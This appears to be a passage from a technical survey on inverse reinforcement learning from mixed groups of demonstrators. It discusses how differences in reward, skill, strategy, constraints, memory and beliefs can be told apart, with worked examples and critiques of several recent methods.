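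The guarantee requires the groups to differ in their transition probabilities at some state and action that both encounter often enough. Two drivers with different rewards on the same roads don't meet this condition, because steering left has the same effect for both. An analyst can avoid this problem by dropping the actions and treating each demonstration as a Markov chain of states. The drivers' choices then affect how often one state follows another, so different policies usually produce different chains. Trips that end at a goal are still a problem, because in the long run the chain spends all its time at the goal, where the drivers don't differ.

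In an 8 × 8 grid with two groups and 1,000 demonstrations, EM labelled 96.6% of demonstrations correctly when it started from the algorithm's output and 73.2% when it started from random values. This is more evidence that EM needs a good starting point. However, Kausik and colleagues gave the two groups the same policy and different transition probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how well the algorithm separates people who differ only in their rewards.

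### Comparing the rewards of two groups

Once the data determine the mixture, each group's policy is known. The ambiguity about its reward is then the same as for a single demonstrator, as Kasahara and Shimotsu point out for the economists' models. Comparing groups by their raw reward weights is therefore risky. Suppose a car is always in exactly one of three lanes, and three groups have these weights.

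| Group | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Groups A and B drive identically, because each of B's weights is 5 more than A's, while A and C prefer opposite sides of the road. Clustering the weights would still put A with C, because their weights are only 2.8 apart and those of A and B are 8.7 apart.

The EPIC distance avoids this mistake. Another option is to compute the EVD in both directions, treating first A's reward and then B's as the true one. If both EVDs are zero, some policy is optimal under both rewards in this environment.

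A third option is to choose every group's representative reward by the same rule. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* derives a formula for the average reward in a bounded part of the feasible set. Its bounds give every policy equal weight before any data arrive, whereas the usual choice, which treats all reward tables with entries between −1 and 1 as equally plausible, favours some policies. The average depends only on the policy and the environment, so groups that behave identically in the same environment get the same reward, though it may not be any group's true reward.

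#### Watching people in more than one environment

People who behave identically can still have different goals. One commuter may take the coast road for the view and another because it is the fastest way to work. Their demonstrations form a single group until roadworks slow the road, so a mixture model can have too few reward functions as well as too many.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose environments that reveal such differences. A second environment with sufficiently different transition probabilities can reveal the r_h changes and the reward of states that nobody can reach in the first environment, even though more demonstrations in the first can't.

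The algorithm starts by collecting demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it collects more wherever behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The main results assume that the learner knows how random the demonstrator is. If the assumed level of randomness is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an additional error.

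The method also assumes a single expert. If the data mix several groups, the analyst has to know which group in one environment corresponds to which group in the other. That is easy if the same named people appear in both. Without names, the analyst could try each possible matching and test for a shared reward.

### Differences in skill

Two people have separate goals if they would still choose differently with the same skill, information and options. A difference in skill is the hardest of these to rule out. Suppose one person goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. They could share a reward under which left is better by 2.2, with β = 1 for the first person and β = 0.18 for the second. Or both could have β = 1, with left better by 2.2 for the first person and by 0.4 for the second. Both explanations predict the same probabilities, so observing this one choice repeatedly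 isn't enough to distinguish them.

A second kind of choice can. Suppose the person who went left 90% of the time chooses the bridge over the tunnel 80% of the time. If neither choice has later consequences, a shared reward requires β to shrink both preferences by the same factor, so the other person should choose the bridge 56% of the time. A figure of 80% would rule out a difference in β alone, and so would 30%. No positive β can reverse a preference in a single choice. (Over several steps it can, as with the clumsy walker who takes the long way round a pit.)

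#### A shared reward with personal errors

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) combines both kinds of difference in a method called IRLEED. The data are labelled by person. Person i has a precision βᵢ and acts on the reward weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward that everyone shares and εᵢ is that person's error about it. The method estimates θ and every βᵢ and εᵢ together by maximum likelihood, using the maximum-entropy model.

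The demonstrations determine at most the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ). This product stays the same if we add something to θ and subtract it from every εᵢ, or if we double βᵢ and halve θ + εᵢ. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood but isn't the only value that does. The likelihood would be just as high with θ = 0 and a separate reward for each person. In the neural-network version, they add a penalty on the errors, which favours a large shared part. If the precisions are equal and the penalty is a sum of squares, the shared reward is the average of the personal ones. For two people whose preferences for left are 2.2 and 0.4, the shared reward would be 1.3, with errors of 0.9 in each direction. Calling these differences errors is an assumption of the model, since both people could know exactly what they want.

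The researchers tested IRLEED in a grid with 121 combinations of precision and accuracy. For each combination, they generated five demonstrators with 40 demonstrations each and repeated the test 100 times. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more on average than those of maximum entropy IRL with a single reward. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were precise but had inaccurate rewards. The researchers drew the reward errors from a bell curve centred on zero, so the errors tended to cancel out. An error that all five demonstrators shared would have stayed in the estimate of θ.

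IRLEED also did well on control tasks. In a simulated lunar landing with imprecise and inaccurate demonstrators, its policy earned 1.28 times as much reward as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for the same underlying method without the personal terms. This shows the personal terms help a learner perform a known task. Beliaev and Pedarsani didn't check the recovered rewards outside the grid, so the control tasks don't show whether the estimated errors were really errors.

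#### Good and bad behaviour in different proportions

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all demonstrators draw on the same two behaviours, one optimal and one suboptimal. Person i's expertise αᵢ is the share of their recorded steps that come from the optimal one. The paper's method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to guess which person produced each state-action pair. If Ann has an expertise of 0.9 and Ben has 0.1, an action that is common in Ann's data and rare in Ben's is probably optimal. The method uses the classifier to score each action, re-estimates everyone's expertise from the scores, and repeats. It then trains a policy to collect high scores.

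The demonstrations alone can't show which behaviour is the good one, because swapping the two behaviours and replacing each αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ fits the data equally well. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to label at least one example. Without that label, the model could equally describe people who divide their time between two goals. Interpreting the model in terms of skill depends on the expert's label and on the assumption that one behaviour is worse.

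The experiments tested LEOS-IL on demonstrators with expertise from 0.1 to 0.9 and, in a harder case, from 0.05 to 0.15. In the harder case, at least 85% of each demonstrator's steps were suboptimal, so a learner that imitated the most common behaviour would have learned a suboptimal one. LEOS-IL outperformed the other methods in both cases and performed nearly as well as methods trained only on the optimal steps.

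#### Declaring how good each person is

An analyst who knows roughly how skilled people are can supply that information directly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the analyst states a limit on how far each person's performance falls below the best possible. The method keeps every reward function under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a person never enlarges this set, and shrinks it if that person has a strict enough limit and spends enough time on new states and actions.

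Kim and colleagues also criticise likelihood methods that give each person a separate β, because these methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even if it isn't optimal. They construct data sets on which such a method still has a substantial error, although their own constraints come arbitrarily close to determining the right set of rewards.

Their approach suggests a check on whether people share a goal. Suppose the rewards for left and right are non-negative and add up to 1, and the two groups that go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are both declared to lose at most 0.1 per choice. The two rewards can then differ by at most 0.11, which is close to indifference, much like the reward that MLIRL fits to the pooled data. Either the groups have different goals or at least one of them is less skilled than declared. The analyst can't use an empty set of rewards as the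 test, because a constant reward always satisfies every limit.

### Different ways to reach the same goal

People can also share a goal, perform equally well and still act differently, like the robot arms that reached the same target with the elbow bent either way. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, use the example of tennis. Every player wants to win, but some rush to the net after serving and others wait to counter-attack. Their method gives strategy i the reward

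Rᵢ(s,a) = R₀(s,a) + αᵢSᵢ(s,a),

where R₀ is the task reward that everyone shares, Sᵢ is the reward for the strategy and αᵢ is its weight. Neural networks represent the rewards. A penalty keeps each combined reward close to the task reward, on the assumption that players care more about the task than about their style.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks and a table tennis robot. The learned task reward correlated highly with the true one, and policies trained on the strategy rewards reproduced the different strategies. The method requires demonstrations already grouped by strategy and assumes they are all nearly optimal for the task.

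Having several strategies helps identify the task, because the shared reward is unlikely to include a habit that only one group has. It can still include a habit that all the groups have. For example, if all the players were right-handed, there would be no reason in the data to separate winning from playing right-handed.

The split between task and style also depends on the penalty, just as the split between reward and error does in IRLEED. Changing the circumstances gives better evidence of whether a style is a goal in itself. If a wall stops the arm from bending its elbow upwards and the arm reaches for the same target with its elbow down, the bend was a way of reaching the target. If the arm instead moves to a different target where it can still bend upwards, the bend mattered for its own sake. For people, the analyst can look for situations where the usual style would lose the point.

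### Forbidden or merely disliked

Two drivers with the same goal may take different routes because only one of their vehicles is allowed on a bridge. A fixed reward function can reproduce the effect of this restriction with a large penalty for crossing the bridge, but the restricted driver then appears to dislike the bridge.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, learn personal rewards together with constraints that apply to everyone. Their method, MOCI, uses EM to fit a mixture of maximum entropy IRL models that share a set of forbidden states. A path that enters one of these states has probability zero, and each group's normalising sum Z includes only the allowed paths.

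After updating the rewards, MOCI forbids one state that no demonstration visited, choosing the one that raises the likelihood most. Forbidding an unvisited state removes paths from Z without removing any recorded path, so it never lowers the likelihood. MOCI therefore needs a threshold to stop it when the gain is small. Even with the threshold, in the paper's example it also forbids ordinary squares that neither kind of walker had a reason to visit.

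The test used 20 unlabelled demonstrations in a grid, ten from a walker who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, or less than one wrong square on average. Two earlier methods, which assume that all demonstrators share one objective, had errors of 0.25 and 0.36.

Little of this improvement seems to come from the second reward function. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with only one, the error over 50 data sets was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two, a small difference given standard deviations of more than 0.03. The average log-likelihood per demonstration rose from −203.732 with one reward function to −203.699 with two. Shah and colleagues call this rise statistically significant, but it totals only 0.66 over 20 demonstrations. Twice the log-likelihood therefore rises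 by 1.3, while AIC's penalty for the second group's four weights and its share would be up to 10. A real difference in preferences can thus be too small for a usual model-selection rule to detect, and the constraints were easy to find without modelling that difference.

MOCI can't represent the case of the drivers and the bridge, because its constraints apply to everyone. A restriction on one driver would appear as that driver's preference. The length of the detour can help distinguish the two. Someone who dislikes the bridge will cross it once the detour is long enough, whereas someone whose vehicle isn't allowed on it should keep taking the detour.

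### Memory and beliefs

If the recorded state omits something that a person remembers, one group can look like two. Suppose everyone starts left or right at random and then repeats the previous move with probability 0.82. After two choices, the data look the same as those from the evenly split groups with fixed preferences. After three, the order of the moves distinguishes the two cases. Fixed preferences make left-left-right and left-right-left equally likely, at 4.5% each. The habit makes them 7.4% and 1.6%, because the second sequence switches direction twice and the first only once.

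An analyst can compare sequences that contain the same choices in a different order, or add the previous action to the state and check whether the second reward function still improves predictions. People may have both habits and different preferences, and for that case Kasahara and Shimotsu ask for six or more steps. Longer memories are harder to rule out because a person could be reacting to something that happened before the recording began.

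Different beliefs are even harder to distinguish from different goals, because they can affect choices without changing anything else in the data. Suppose two drivers both want the fastest route, but one wrongly believes that a bridge is closed. If the bridge really were closed for one group of drivers, the recorded outcomes would differ, and Kausik and colleagues designed their algorithm to find such differences. But a false belief changes only which road the driver chooses. MLIRL plans with the true transition probabilities for everyone, so it would attribute the detour to a lower reward for crossing the bridge.

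Instead of fitting separate reward functions, the analyst could fit one and let each group have its own beliefs about the transition probabilities. But those beliefs add many unknowns, and both explanations may fit recordings from a single environment equally well. Observing how people respond to new information can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose one driver avoids a bridge that another driver uses. If the first driver starts using the bridge after learning that it is open, the two drivers probably had the same goal. If the first driver believes the news and still avoids the bridge, a different reward becomes more likely.
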